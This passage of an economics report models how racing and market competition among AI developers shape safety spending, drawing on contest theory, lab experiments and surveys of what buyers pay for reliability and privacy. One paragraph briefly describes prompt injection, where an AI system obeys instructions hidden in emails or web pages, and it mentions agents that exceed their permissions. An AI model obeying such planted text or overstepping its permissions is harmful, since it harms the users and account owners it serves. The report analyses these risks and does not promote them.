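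$$\frac{N-1}{N^2} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1 + \pi/N} \cdot r \;\le\; \text{survival elasticity}$$

where $N$ is the number of players. The left side is the temptation to loosen restrictions a little for an advantage over the others. The survival elasticity is the percentage by which the chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls when a player loosens its restrictions by 1%. With three players and $\pi = 0.1$, the left side is about 0.02 at $r = 1$ and 0.06 at $r = 3$. If players differ in how much they want to win, only the keenest one's $\pi$ counts, because that player is the first to break away.

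When the sharpness is high enough, no level of restraint satisfies the condition, and everyone takes the greatest possible risk. In Polborn's example, the risk rises linearly as players loosen their restrictions. With three players and $\pi = 0.1$, his formula gives a chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium of 2% at $r = 1$, 6% at $r = 3$ and 39% at $r = 30$. The estimates above put $r$ at roughly 1.3 to 2.4 in the chat market, which would place his players near the safe end of this range, but a race to a decisive invention could be much sharper than a market for subscriptions.

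In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that shifts resources from speed to safety spends no extra money, and its only loss is a lower chance of reaching AGI first. When the industry's resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and the risk of catastrophe on reaching AGI rises. Above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though each expects to lose by reaching AGI. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (UChicago Harris, 2026).

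In the same model, a firm loses less than usual by slowing down if it can convince its rivals that it will develop AGI more slowly and safely, because they should then slow down too. The promise must be credible, since rivals would have no reason to slow down if the firm could quietly speed up again.

### Whose systems can do harm

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's safety matters, because the other teams never release anything. In Polborn's, every player has a product in use, and the most dangerous one determines the risk for all. This largely explains why adding competitors has different effects in the two models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each extra team lowers every other team's chance of winning, so each cares less about the safety of an AI it will probably never release. An extra team always raises the danger when teams know either nothing or everything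 about capabilities. In Polborn's model, a reckless player endangers itself whether or not it wins, and an extra rival reduces what it can gain from recklessness. If winning is worth no more to a player than avoiding a catastrophe ($\pi$ of 1 or less), the danger is greatest with two rivals.

As an invented example, suppose each of three developers has a system with a 1% chance of causing a disaster once released. If only the winner releases its system, the chance of a disaster is 1%. If all three divide the market and their systems fail independently, it is close to 3%. If one developer then halves its own risk to 0.5% without lowering its score, the overall chance of a disaster falls by only 0.17 percentage points in the race, because that developer has only one chance in three of winning. In the divided market, it falls by 0.49 points. In Polborn's version, it doesn't fall until the other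 two do the same.

If the precaution slows the developer down, it helps less in a race. Suppose halving the risk lowers the developer's score by 10%, at a sharpness of 3. Its chance of winning drops from 33.3% to 26.7%, and its more dangerous rivals become more likely to win. The overall chance of disaster is then 0.87%, compared with 0.83% if the precaution had not lowered its score. A similar effect occurs in a divided market with everyday harms such as bad advice, which grow with usage. A careful developer that loses customers to careless ones prevents less harm than its own safety record suggests.

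### Evidence that races lower quality

Good data on AI races don't exist yet, but scientists have long raced to publish first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database. The database rates every structure by objective measures of how well it fits the experimental data, so Hill and Stein could measure the quality of the work separately from its importance. They analysed 20,434 structures of proteins that nobody had solved before. For each one, they estimated the project's potential, meaning how often other scientists would be expected to cite it, from features known in advance, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it.

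Projects at the 90th percentile of potential were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to face a competing team than those at the 10th percentile. Researchers finished the higher-potential projects more than two months sooner, and their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. Hill and Stein argue that important projects attract more rivals, and that the fear of coming second makes each team stop work earlier. Their model predicts that teams will stop sooner still when the winner's reward is larger compared with the runner-up's.

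Important proteins might be harder to solve, which would lower quality without any race. Controlling for protein size barely changed the results. Hill and Stein also looked at structural genomics groups, which receive government money to solve a wide variety of structures and care less about publishing first. About 20% of their structures ever appear in journals, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. Quality falls less with potential in these groups, but it should fall just as much if difficulty were the whole explanation. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with scientists from several fields. Those led to expect more competition on a project planned to work faster and make fewer quality checks.

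The biologists rushed even though coming second lost them only part of the reward. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to publication were 2.6% less likely to publish at all. Their papers received 21% fewer citations, according to Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science*. In this report's terms, the winner and loser split most of the prize and compete for the rest. A contest can therefore make people hurry without being winner-take-all, although scientists may fear being scooped more than the figures justify.

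After the race, later teams deposited better structures of the same proteins and eventually recovered most of the lost quality. But improving a structure usually takes a completely new experiment, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 improving structures that others had rushed. The first team could have done the careful work for less money, but it didn't have to pay for the repairs. An AI developer that expects its customers or rivals to deal with its faults would have the same reason to hurry. The comparison has limits, since a poor protein structure harms almost nobody before a better one replaces it.

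Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online for an artificial AI race and analysed the choices of 338 of them, nearly all in pairs. Each participant played a company, under much the same rules as the race game in *Humans Are More Diverse*, and advanced 1 step in a safe round or 1.5 in an unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The prize was 100 units of money, worth £2. An unsafe winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, and the chance of this rose with the fraction of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

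From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they did not. Results from a separate test of people's taste for gambling did not predict who would play unsafely either. The researchers added the 10% group later, and its higher figure is hard to interpret because about 69% of that group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant when the researchers accounted for nationality and other characteristics.

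The rules of the game help to explain why the risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe, a participant who also always plays safe ties and gets 50 units, while one who plays unsafe in a single round finishes half a step ahead and wins 100. Even in the 90% group, one unsafe choice in nine carries only a 10% risk of a setback, so the expected prize is about 90. Playing safe in all nine rounds instead of eight therefore costs about 40 units. The theory predicts such a large loss for a tiny difference in progress when the best performer takes everything and luck plays no part in performance.

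The paper's title comes from an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance. People were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so. For participants who had just played safe, the odds were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice as after a safe one. This pattern appeared in every version of the analysis. The effect of falling behind is less certain. Among pairs who had both just played safe, being further behind went with more unsafe choices, but the result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among participants who had just played unsafe, the estimates were slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that each choice depends on the whole history of a race, so these patterns do not show cause and effect.

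Every participant had one rival and the same prize, so the experiment can't show how much more safely people would have played without a race. Unsafe development also earned 1.4 units more per round, whatever the rival did, so even a player with no interest in the prize had a reason to choose it.

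## Safety budgets that contain both kinds of precaution

A developer's safety budget usually pays for both kinds of precaution, such as work on hallucinations and months of testing before a release. The safety mix, $m$, is the fraction of the budget that goes to quality-raising precautions. It determines whether sharper competition raises or lowers the cost of the budget as a whole.

### The neutral mix

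Suppose a developer adds one unit to its safety budget and splits it between the two kinds in the proportions $m$ and $1-m$. Its score changes by

$$m\,e - (1-m)\,d$$

The two effects cancel when $m = d/(e+d)$, which is the neutral mix. In the invented example, a quality-raising unit adds 0.2% to the score and a slowing unit takes away 0.5%, so the neutral mix is 0.5 divided by 0.7, or about 71%. The net marginal cost of the mixed unit is

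$$c - V r\,p(1-p)\,\big[\,m\,e - (1-m)\,d\,\big]$$

Market value, sharpness and the developer's share all multiply the whole bracket, so they can't change its sign. For given values of $e$ and $d$, the neutral mix therefore doesn't depend on the size of the market or the number of developers. The table gives the cost of a unit with a $100 million outlay for one of three equal developers in a $100 billion market.

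| Safety mix | $r = 1$ | $r = 3$ | $r = 5.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $133 million | $200 million | $275 million |
| 71% (neutral) | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 80% | $87 million | $60 million | $30 million |
| 90% | $71 million | $13 million | −$52 million |

With an even split, safety becomes more expensive as competition sharpens. With 80% of the money going to quality-raising precautions, it becomes cheaper.

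A neutral budget still costs money, so safety pays for itself only with a higher share of quality-raising units. At $r = 3$ the share needed is about 93%. Each quality-raising unit then earns a net 33 million dollars and each slowing unit costs 433 million, so a developer needs thirteen quality-raising units to cover one slowing unit. The share needed falls to 84% at $r = 5.25$ and keeps falling towards 71% as competition sharpens. Below $r = 2.25$ no mix pays for itself, because even quality-raising units lose money.

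The neutral mix depends only on the ratio of $e$ to $d$. If customers valued the reliability work half as much, its share of the neutral mix would rise to 83%. If the slowing unit took only 0.1% off the score, that share would fall to 33%. A developer could estimate the ratio from votes like those Caoui analysed, because dividing $r \cdot e$ by $r \cdot d$ cancels the unknown $r$. The developer could measure the effect of a delay by asking users to compare the model it is holding back with the one already on sale.

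A company can also be above the neutral mix in one contest and below it in another. In a race where only the arrival date counts, $e$ is zero at best, so the neutral mix is 100%. If reliability work slows the developer, $e$ is negative and every mix lowers the score.

### What developers choose for themselves

A developer that could pick its own precautions at $r = 3$ would buy the thirteen quality-raising units and skip the slowing one. To see where its spending would settle, we can write the score as a product of three terms:

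$$A = x^a \cdot q^b \cdot \exp(-d\,s)$$

Here $x$ is spending on capability, $q$ is spending on quality-raising precautions, and $s$ is the number of units of slowing precaution. The exponents $a$ and $b$ are the percentages by which the score rises when $x$ or $q$, respectively, rises by 1%.

If a developer spends 1% more on $q$, its score rises by $b$ percent. That is worth $V r\,p(1-p)\,b$ divided by 100, and it costs $q$ divided by 100. The developer keeps adding to $q$ until the two are equal. Among $n$ equal developers each share is $1/n$, so in equilibrium each spends

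$$q = r\,b\,V\,\frac{n-1}{n^2}$$

Capability spending follows the same formula with $a$ in place of $b$.

Slowing precautions win no customers, so a developer buys them only to avoid a loss of its own, such as a lawsuit or an accident that would ruin its business. It stops when the next unit would save it less than

$$c + d\,r\,V\,\frac{n-1}{n^2}$$

External harm, meaning damage to people other than the developer and its customers, appears in neither formula.

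Suppose $a$ is 0.4, $b$ is 0.1, and the other numbers stay the same. The first unit of the slowing precaution saves the developer 500 million dollars in expected losses, and each further unit saves 20 million less than the one before.

| Each developer's spending | $r = 1$ | $r = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | $8.9 billion | $17.8 billion |
| Quality-raising precautions | $2.2 billion | $4.4 billion |
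| Slowing precautions | $1.5 billion (15 units) | $0.9 billion (9 units) |
| Safety mix | 60% | 83% |

When sharpness doubles, spending on quality-raising precautions doubles and spending on slowing precautions falls by 40%. The total safety budget grows from 3.7 billion to 5.3 billion dollars, so someone looking only at the total would conclude that competition had made the industry more careful. Whether the public is safer depends on how much harm the six abandoned units of slowing precautions would have prevented.

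If the same market has ten developers instead of three, and $r$ is 1, each spends 0.9 billion dollars on quality-raising precautions instead of 2.2 billion, because each has a smaller share to defend. The industry's total spending on these precautions still rises, from 6.7 billion dollars to 9 billion. Each developer also buys 18 units of the slowing precaution instead of 15, if its private losses from an accident stay the same.

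Once developers choose $q$, the neutral mix depends on sharpness, because a developer that already spends heavily on reliability gains less from spending more. In this example, another 100 million dollars adds 0.45% to the score at $r = 1$ but only 0.22% at $r = 2$, so the neutral mix rises from 53% to 69%.

### Contests with several activities

*Multi-activity contests* (Arbatskaya and Mialon, 2010) models two players who can improve their chances in several ways at once. Its examples include firms that seek government money by becoming more efficient and by lobbying, and researchers who improve both the content and the writing of a paper. Each player's score is the product of their efforts, each raised to an exponent specific to that activity, and the two scores determine the odds of winning.

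They showed that this formula follows from a few conditions on how a contest should behave. One is that a third player's efforts don't change the odds between the other two. Another is that nobody's chances change if all players double their effort in one activity, so it doesn't matter whether effort is measured in hours or minutes.

In Arbatskaya and Mialon's model, two equal players in equilibrium each spend on every activity a quarter of the prize times that activity's exponent. Our result for quality-raising precautions matches theirs when $n$ is 2, because the exponent in our notation is $r \cdot b$ and $(n-1)/n^2$ is then a quarter. Their model includes only activities that improve a player's chances. We add precautions that slow capability and allow for more than two developers.

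In their model, total spending depends on the sum of the exponents over all activities. Two equal players together spend half that sum times the prize, so each additional activity that customers reward raises both players' spending while each still wins half the time. In the example above, the sum at $r = 3$ reaches 1.5, the break-even limit for three developers, even before anyone pays for a slowing precaution. When customers care about reliability as well as capability, developers therefore make less profit and have less to spend on precautions that lose money.

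Equal players would both gain from agreeing to limit one activity, but Arbatskaya and Mialon show that each has a reason to break the agreement when the prize is large, the activity is influential and cheap, and the limit is tight. Equal players have a reason to break any limit below what they would otherwise spend. An agreement to limit reliability spending would also hurt customers.

A limit on capability spending would leave quality-raising spending unchanged if the developers were equal. If they aren't, the effect depends on whether capability widens or narrows the gap between them. Suppose two developers compete for 100 billion dollars at $r = 2$, with the exponents from our example, and one pays half as much for computing power as the other. Each then spends 4.6 billion dollars on quality-raising precautions. If a tight limit on capability work removed the advantage, each would spend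 5 billion, because the contest would be closer. If instead the developer that is weaker in capability is stronger in reliability, competition in capability keeps the two level, and limiting it reduces the effort that both put into reliability.

### Why safety stops paying at the margin

A common argument for safety spending is that it pays for itself because customers prefer reliable products. In the equilibrium above, this is true of quality-raising precautions as a whole. If one of the three developers cut its spending on them by 90% at $r = 1$, it would save 2 billion dollars and lose 4.9 billion in market value. A study comparing careful developers with careless ones could therefore correctly find that safety spending is profitable.

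Further spending on quality-raising precautions doesn't pay for itself, because a developer that understands its customers has already bought every unit that earns more than it costs. If it spends 1% more, it pays 22.2 million dollars and earns back 22.1 million, a net cost of about 100,000 dollars. If it spends 10% more, it pays 222 million and earns back 212 million, a net cost of 10 million. The net cost is about a hundred times as large for ten times the increase, so only small increases are almost free. Doubling the budget would have a net cost of about 660 million.

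These figures apply when one developer acts alone. If its rivals matched a 1% increase, each would pay the full 22 million.

The same reasoning applies to a slowing precaution that protects the developer itself. In our example, the developer stops buying after 15 units. The sixteenth would cost 211 million dollars and save 200 million in private losses, so a requirement to buy it would cost the developer only 11 million net. But if a precaution protects only outsiders, the developer has no reason to buy any of it. A requirement to buy the first unit then costs the full 211 million at $r = 1$, which is more than two dollars per dollar of outlay, or 322 million at $r = 2$, which is more than three.

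Commercial incentives therefore fall furthest short for precautions that both slow the developer and protect people who aren't its customers. Telling developers that reliability sells doesn't help close this gap, because they have already acted on that fact.

The argument assumes that developers know what customers will pay for and can afford to supply it. A developer that underestimates the demand for reliability, or can't hire the people to provide it, may still have profitable precautions left to buy. The argument also relies on multiplying the terms of the score, so a developer that spends nothing on reliability scores zero. This fits a market where nobody buys an unreliable product, however capable it is.

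Suppose instead that the score is a sum of capability and reliability terms, so that enough capability can make up for poor reliability. If returns don't diminish, a developer spends its whole budget on whichever raises the score more per dollar. When a dollar of reliability work raises the score only 80% as much as a dollar of capability work, the developer spends nothing on reliability, and the first dollar that a customer group or a regulator persuades it to spend on reliability costs it 20 cents net. If returns do diminish, the developer buys some of both and the marginal argument applies again.

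### A fixed pool of computing power and staff

This section has so far assumed that developers can always spend more money on quality without cutting anything else. Over a few months, this may be impossible. According to Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. The company also reports that demand has historically exceeded its capacity. Experienced researchers are similarly scarce.

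If the pool is fixed, more quality-raising work means less capability work. A developer scores highest by dividing what it doesn't use for slowing precautions between capability and quality in the ratio of $a$ to $b$. With our exponents, 80% goes to capability and 20% to quality, however sharp the competition is. Sharper competition can then increase quality-raising work only by taking resources from slowing precautions, and four fifths of those resources go to capability.

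At the best division, moving a little computing power from capability to reliability leaves the score unchanged, so $e$ is zero and the neutral mix is 100%. Any slowing precaution in the extra unit lowers the score, even one that delays nothing directly, because it uses part of the pool. If slowing precautions already take 5% of the pool, one more percentage point reduces what is left from 95% to 94%, which lowers the score by about 0.5%. At $r = 1$ the developer loses about 117 million dollars in market value, although it has bought no additional chips.

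Gan adds customers as a competing use of the same chips. A single laboratory starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. A regulator wants more safety research and must decide whether to take the computing power from customers or from capability research. If it comes from customers, they get less service in the meantime, but every new capability still arrives on time. Taking it from capability research leaves the customers' share unchanged, but better models arrive later and customers wait longer for the chips that will become free when the research is finished.

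The better source depends on how much of that freed computing power customers could use. On the paper's illustrative numbers, taking computing power from customers reduces risk more per unit of lost service than taking it from research if customers could use more than 63.5% of the laboratory's total after the research ends. If they could use the whole 95% left after safety research, the advantage is about a third. If they could use only their original 45%, research is the better source by about the same margin.

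The initial split of computing power between research and customers also matters. One frontier laboratory's accounts for 2026 show that at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. From these figures, Gan finds that a developer loses less by taking computing power from research than from customers, even if customers could use all the computing power that research gave up. This finding is tentative because the 73% may include uses other than capability research.

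The companion paper measures cost in services lost to customers and has no prices or competing laboratories, so it doesn't give a developer's own net marginal cost. We can estimate part of that cost by combining the paper's results with the model of three racing laboratories. Each percentage point of computing power taken from research delays the finish by 0.11 months, which lowers a laboratory's chance of beating two equal rivals by about 0.18 percentage points, or 180 million dollars when the prize is 100 billion. Taking the same computing power from customers doesn't lower that chance. A laboratory that cared mainly about winning would therefore take the computing power for safety research from customers, even where a regulator would choose otherwise.

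The race model shows this tendency in an extreme form because the laboratories' payoffs exclude revenue from customers. When Gan raises every laboratory's safety share from 5% to 10%, they increase capability research from 50% to 58.9% of their computing power. At a 25% safety share, they put the other 75% into capability research and leave nothing for customers. Extra safety knowledge makes speed less dangerous, so each laboratory speeds up. The modelled chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to 53.6%, but the extra speed cancels part of the improvement. Real laboratories need income from customers, so they would probably not go this far.

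### A safety tax that can be negative

Jensen and colleagues give their safety tax a precise form, which describes how performance affects the work of making a system safe. In slightly different notation, the odds that a developer avoids a disaster are

$$S = k \cdot X_s^{\alpha} \cdot P^{-\theta}$$

where $X_s$ is the computing power spent on safety, $P$ is the system's performance, $k$ is a constant and $\alpha$ measures how well safety responds to computing power. The parameter $\theta$ is the safety tax.

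Suppose a developer has a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster, or odds of 9 to 1, and then doubles its system's performance. If $\theta$ is 1, the odds halve and the chance falls to 82%. The developer then needs four times as much safety computing to return to 90% if $\alpha$ is one half. If $\theta$ is −1, the odds double and the chance rises to 95% without any extra safety work.

The tax, $\theta$, determines whether cheaper computing power makes a race between equal developers safer. If performance is proportional to computing power raised to the power $\beta$, then doubling the computing power for both safety and performance multiplies the odds of safety by $2^{\alpha - \theta\beta}$. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at one half, the odds rise by 41% when $\theta$ is 0 and fall by 29% when it is 2. Jensen and colleagues find that more expensive computing power makes a safe outcome more likely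 only if $\theta$ is greater than $\alpha/\beta$, here 1. They couldn't solve the model with algebra, so they computed the equilibrium for many combinations of parameters and report patterns that held in every case they tested.

Cheaper computing power for only one developer can raise or lower the chance of a safe outcome, depending on the size of the discount. Unless $\theta$ is low, a modest discount lowers it. With a large enough discount, rivals can hardly compete, and the favoured developer can shift its focus from performance to safety. This result depends on the prize having a fixed size. If the developer also valued performance for its own sake, it might keep trying to improve performance even after its rivals could no longer compete.

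A negative safety tax means that a system becomes easier to make safe as its performance improves. It can be confused with a quality-raising precaution, but it implies nothing about whether buyers want safety. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a developer's chance of winning is its performance divided by the total performance of all developers. A developer that doubled its safety spending while keeping its performance the same would be less likely to cause a disaster but no more likely to win.

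Their example of a low or negative safety tax is the market for self-driving cars, where safety is closer to a quality-raising precaution because a safer car attracts buyers. A model of that market would have to make the chance of winning depend on safety as well as performance, as it depends on $q$ in the score above. Safety can also attract buyers when the tax is positive. For example, a more powerful medical chatbot might be harder to make safe, while hospitals pay more for the safe version.

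## Precautions that customers reward

Customers reward a precaution when it spares them a loss, so the reward depends on who bears the cost when an AI system fails. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) models the choice between a chat assistant and an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks instead of only answering questions. In slightly simplified notation, the customer's expected cost of a task is

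$$\text{cost} = \text{time} + (1-R)\,C_f + \text{friction}$$

where $R$ is the system's reliability (its chance of doing the task correctly), $C_f$ is the cost of a failure and friction is the effort of using the system. One more percentage point of reliability is therefore worth 1% of $C_f$ on each task. If a failure means rewriting an email, at a cost of 5 dollars, the extra point is worth 5 cents. If it means a faulty contract that costs 5,000 dollars, the same point is worth 50 dollars.

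### Who bears the failure

Professionals who answer for the accuracy of their work lose the most when a model invents facts. A lawyer who cites court cases that don't exist may lose both the case and the client, so lawyers have good reason to pay for a model that invents fewer cases. Someone using a model to settle an argument about football loses almost nothing from a mistake and may never notice it.

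Businesses that connect a model to other software have problems when it follows instructions inconsistently. If an ordering system expects a date and receives a paragraph, the order stops until an employee fixes it. The business sees the failure at once and can count the hours lost, so more reliable instruction-following is probably the easiest of these precautions to sell.

Resistance to manipulated inputs is harder to sell to private users. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or a web page, and an AI system that reads the text may obey them as if they came from its user. This first harms the person or company whose accounts the system can reach. Most private users have probably never heard of such attacks, but large companies employ people who understand the risk. According to Verdantix's *Global Corporate Survey 2026*, security credentials are among the main things companies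 look for when buying AI agents, and worries about cybersecurity and data are the main obstacle to wider use.

A leak of private data harms the user and any employer whose secrets were in the conversation. It may harm the people the user wrote about just as much, but they don't choose the product.

When an agent exceeds its permissions, the owner of the account it misuses is usually the first to lose. The cost formula shows how much unreliability that owner should accept. Suppose an agent saves 5 dollars of time and effort per task compared with a chat assistant. If a failure costs 50 dollars, the agent can be ten percentage points less reliable and still be the better choice, but if a failure costs 5,000 dollars, it can be only a tenth of a point less reliable. People who use agents to sort photographs should therefore care much less about permissions than people who let them make payments.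 Blackbox's *The Delegation Contract*, a survey of 1,050 people, found that 44% would confine agents to limited actions in apps they had chosen. Blackbox ran the survey with Sumsub, which sells identity checks and so gains from such worries.

### How a model's supplier gets paid for safety

Many people use AI through a business that didn't train it, like the travel agency with the chatbot. In Tsoy's model, the company that trained the AI can still be paid for safety. One provider supplies an AI to several competing firms. When the AI gives bad advice, the firms lose reputation or pay fines, while the provider loses nothing directly.

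The provider first decides how much safety training data to collect. Each firm then negotiates with the provider over the fee for using the model, collects extra safety data, and decides how much to produce. Tsoy solves the game backwards, starting with production. A firm with lower costs produces more and takes sales from its competitors, so safety data that cuts the cost of accidents also wins customers.

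As described earlier, a firm's cost per unit is $a + b/n^{\beta}$, where $n$ is the effective amount of safety data. The firm keeps collecting data until one more example costs as much as it saves, at a total of

$$k_m = \left(\frac{\beta\, b\, A}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the price of an example and $A$ is how sensitive the firm's profit is to its cost per unit. If $\beta$ is one half and the fraction in brackets is one million, the firm wants 10,000 examples. If accidents become twice as expensive ($b$ doubles), it wants about 15,900.

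The provider's data counts towards this total, but it is less relevant to any one firm's work, so $n$ examples from the provider replace only $n^{\rho}$ of the firm's own, with $\rho$ between 0 and 1. If $\rho$ is one half, a million examples from the provider replace 1,000 of the firm's, so the firm collects 9,000 instead of 10,000 and its product is exactly as safe as before. More data from the provider saves firms money without making their products safer, until it covers everything a firm wants.

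The provider recovers part of this saving through its fee, depending on its bargaining power. If it charges a flat subscription that captures half of the gain, and $\rho$ is again one half, it collects only a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's total profit. If it charges per unit of usage, it captures less and invests less. The firms would gain by jointly paying the provider to do more, but they don't because each bargains separately.

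Competition has the opposite effect on the firms that build on the model. A firm that makes its chatbot safer takes some of its new customers from competitors, and it ignores their loss. With three firms whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and $\beta$ at one half, Tsoy's formulas imply that each firm aims for 41% more safety data than would be best for the industry's profit. But with ten firms instead of three, each aims for 36% less data because it has a smaller business to protect. More firms also make the provider's data more worthwhile, since every firm benefits from it, and with enough of them the provider may do all the safety work.

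Tsoy also compares the firms' safety spending with the level that would be best for consumers and companies together. With three firms, spending exceeds that level if product similarity is above about 0.78, and with eleven firms, it does so above 0.4. But this measure leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, so firms that spend "too much" by this standard may still spend too little to protect the public.

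In the contest formulas, safety that customers value increases a developer's share, while in Tsoy's model it increases the provider's price. When Tsoy extends the model to several providers, they still find their customers before choosing how much to spend on safety, so better safety can't win a customer from a rival. Competition then lowers fees but doesn't change safety spending. A provider that could also attract its rivals' customers would have a second reason to invest in safety, so the model may understate the incentive where switching is easy.

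The two assumptions mentioned earlier, that no accident is catastrophic and that extra safety data never makes an AI model less useful, also limit the result. Tsoy defends the second by arguing that firms have already chosen the balance between caution and usefulness that costs them least, and that more data only helps the AI model reach it. Tsoy's analysis therefore excludes precautions that slow capability.

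### What people pay in experiments

Anthis, Cha and colleagues tested whether people will pay real money for accuracy. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), 577 US adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail one, three or five of them. They then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, each worth 50 cents if the tool drew it correctly. The experimenters drew a random price for each task, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think using the tool is worth.

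The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. A 50-cent reward is worth 45 cents with a 90% chance of success and 25 cents with a 50% chance, so the tool's value fell by 20 cents while bids fell by only 6. Participants wrote their own instructions for the tool, so they may have expected different results from those they had watched. Still, people seem to notice errors but lower their bids by less than the tool's value falls.

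We can use these bids to roughly estimate a score effect. Each percentage point of errors lowered bids by about 0.15 cents, or 0.6% of the average bid. If customers respond to a one-point drop in the error rate as they would to a 0.6% price cut, the price response that Demirer and colleagues measured implies about 0.7% more usage. The invented quality-raising unit, which adds 0.2% to the score, would then equal a cut of about a fifth of a percentage point in the error rate. Because the estimate combines bids based on one tool's errors with the behavior of buyers of quite different services, only its order of magnitude is informative.

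People also paid for privacy in an experiment with real payoffs. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), 610 participants could use a personalised AI assistant for a shopping task. For some, using it risked a data leak that would cost them money in a later round of bargaining. Others faced the same financial risk, unrelated to privacy. When participants knew the risk was 30%, about half of each group used the assistant. When they knew only that it was between 10% and 50%, the threat to privacy made them less likely to use it. Participants also bid more than the financial risk justified for a label guaranteeing no leak. A developer may therefore gain more by making its protection certain and visible than by improving it.

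Larger studies ask people to choose between hypothetical products. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 US users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each user made six choices, each between two subscription plans that differed in price and data handling. Zou used these choices to estimate how much more per month people would pay for each data protection.

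| Feature of the plan | All tasks | Non-sensitive tasks | Highly sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human reads the conversations | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | about the same | about the same |
| No training on the conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

Users valued protection more where a leak would hurt more, as the cost formula predicts. The amounts are probably too high, because nobody had to pay them. Only 18% of these users had ever paid for a plan with better privacy, and about 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Zou works at the company Profound and describes the figures as relative values, not market prices.

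Trust may have more effect on whether people pay for AI than on how much they pay. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about AI agents, people with more trust in AI were more likely to say they would pay a monthly fee (odds ratio 1.52), but among those willing to pay, trust didn't predict the amount. Privacy concern didn't predict who would pay, but among people willing to make a single payment, those more concerned about privacy offered more. If those answers reflect behaviour, a reputation for reliability brings in customers, while privacy can support a higher price among people already willing to buy. A survey can't show whether trust causes people to pay or whether people who like AI both trust it and pay for it.

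### What business buyers say

The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* suggests that concerns about accuracy and data security neither prevented nor delayed AI use at most businesses willing to explore the technology. Technopolis Group, which carried out the research with IFF Research, says the work covered 3,500 businesses and 100 interviews between February and May 2025. Only 16% of the businesses used AI, and those that didn't most often said they had no need for it or lacked the skills.

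YouGov's *Will AI replace traditional software tools for small businesses in the UK*, by contrast, found that 65% of small businesses that already use software named reliability and accuracy as a top barrier to adopting AI, and 51% named data security and privacy. Both findings can be true if businesses consider unreliability a drawback but not a decisive one. YouGov also asked about barriers directly, which invites people to name some. When the UK's Office for National Statistics tracked the same subject, 41% of businesses reported no barriers, according to The Next Web, though many of these were already using AI in limited ways.

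In Gartner's *When you evaluate AI software vendors, what is your top priority*, an informal online poll of 70 people, 36% put performance and accuracy first, 29% chose ease of integration and 23% chose privacy and security. The question excluded cost. Futurum included price and found that 51% of organisations named data handling and privacy controls as a criterion, against 45% for price. These results show that buyers notice such precautions, but they can't be turned into a score effect, because respondents didn't have to give up anything to get the precautions.

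Surveys by companies that sell AI tend to report more enthusiasm. In Perspective AI's *The $2.3 Billion Disconnect* (2025), 32 of 43 business buyers interviewed refused to accept 10% less accuracy for 20% faster integration. The question at least posed a trade-off, but the sample is tiny and Perspective AI sells to such buyers. AlphaSense's *The 2026 State of AI for Business and Finance* reports that accuracy has become the feature buyers want most, ahead of privacy, output quality and speed, though AlphaSense sells research software and surveyed people already engaged with AI.

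The same contrast appears among consumers. Pearl, an AI company, found that 61% of millennials and 42% of Generation Z would pay for AI if it gave more accurate answers, according to EMARKETER's *Consumers will pay up for more accurate AI responses*. EMARKETER's *AI assistants face consumer skepticism, value concerns* reports that 71% of US adults in a YouGov survey for ZDNET and Aberdeen Research said they wouldn't pay extra for AI assistant features. The questions differ, because Pearl asked people to imagine a better product than the one they have.

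### When price or capability counts for more

Price was the main reason for 38% of the choices in Zou's experiment, more than any single protection. Ash, Capozza and Galletta, in *Demand for Conversational AI*, ran a similar experiment with 1,989 people in the US and five uses of AI, from administrative help to romance. Privacy affected demand, but making the product free raised interest sharply. The increase was smaller for companionship and romance. A developer that funds reliability work by raising its price may therefore lose customers to a cheaper and less careful rival.

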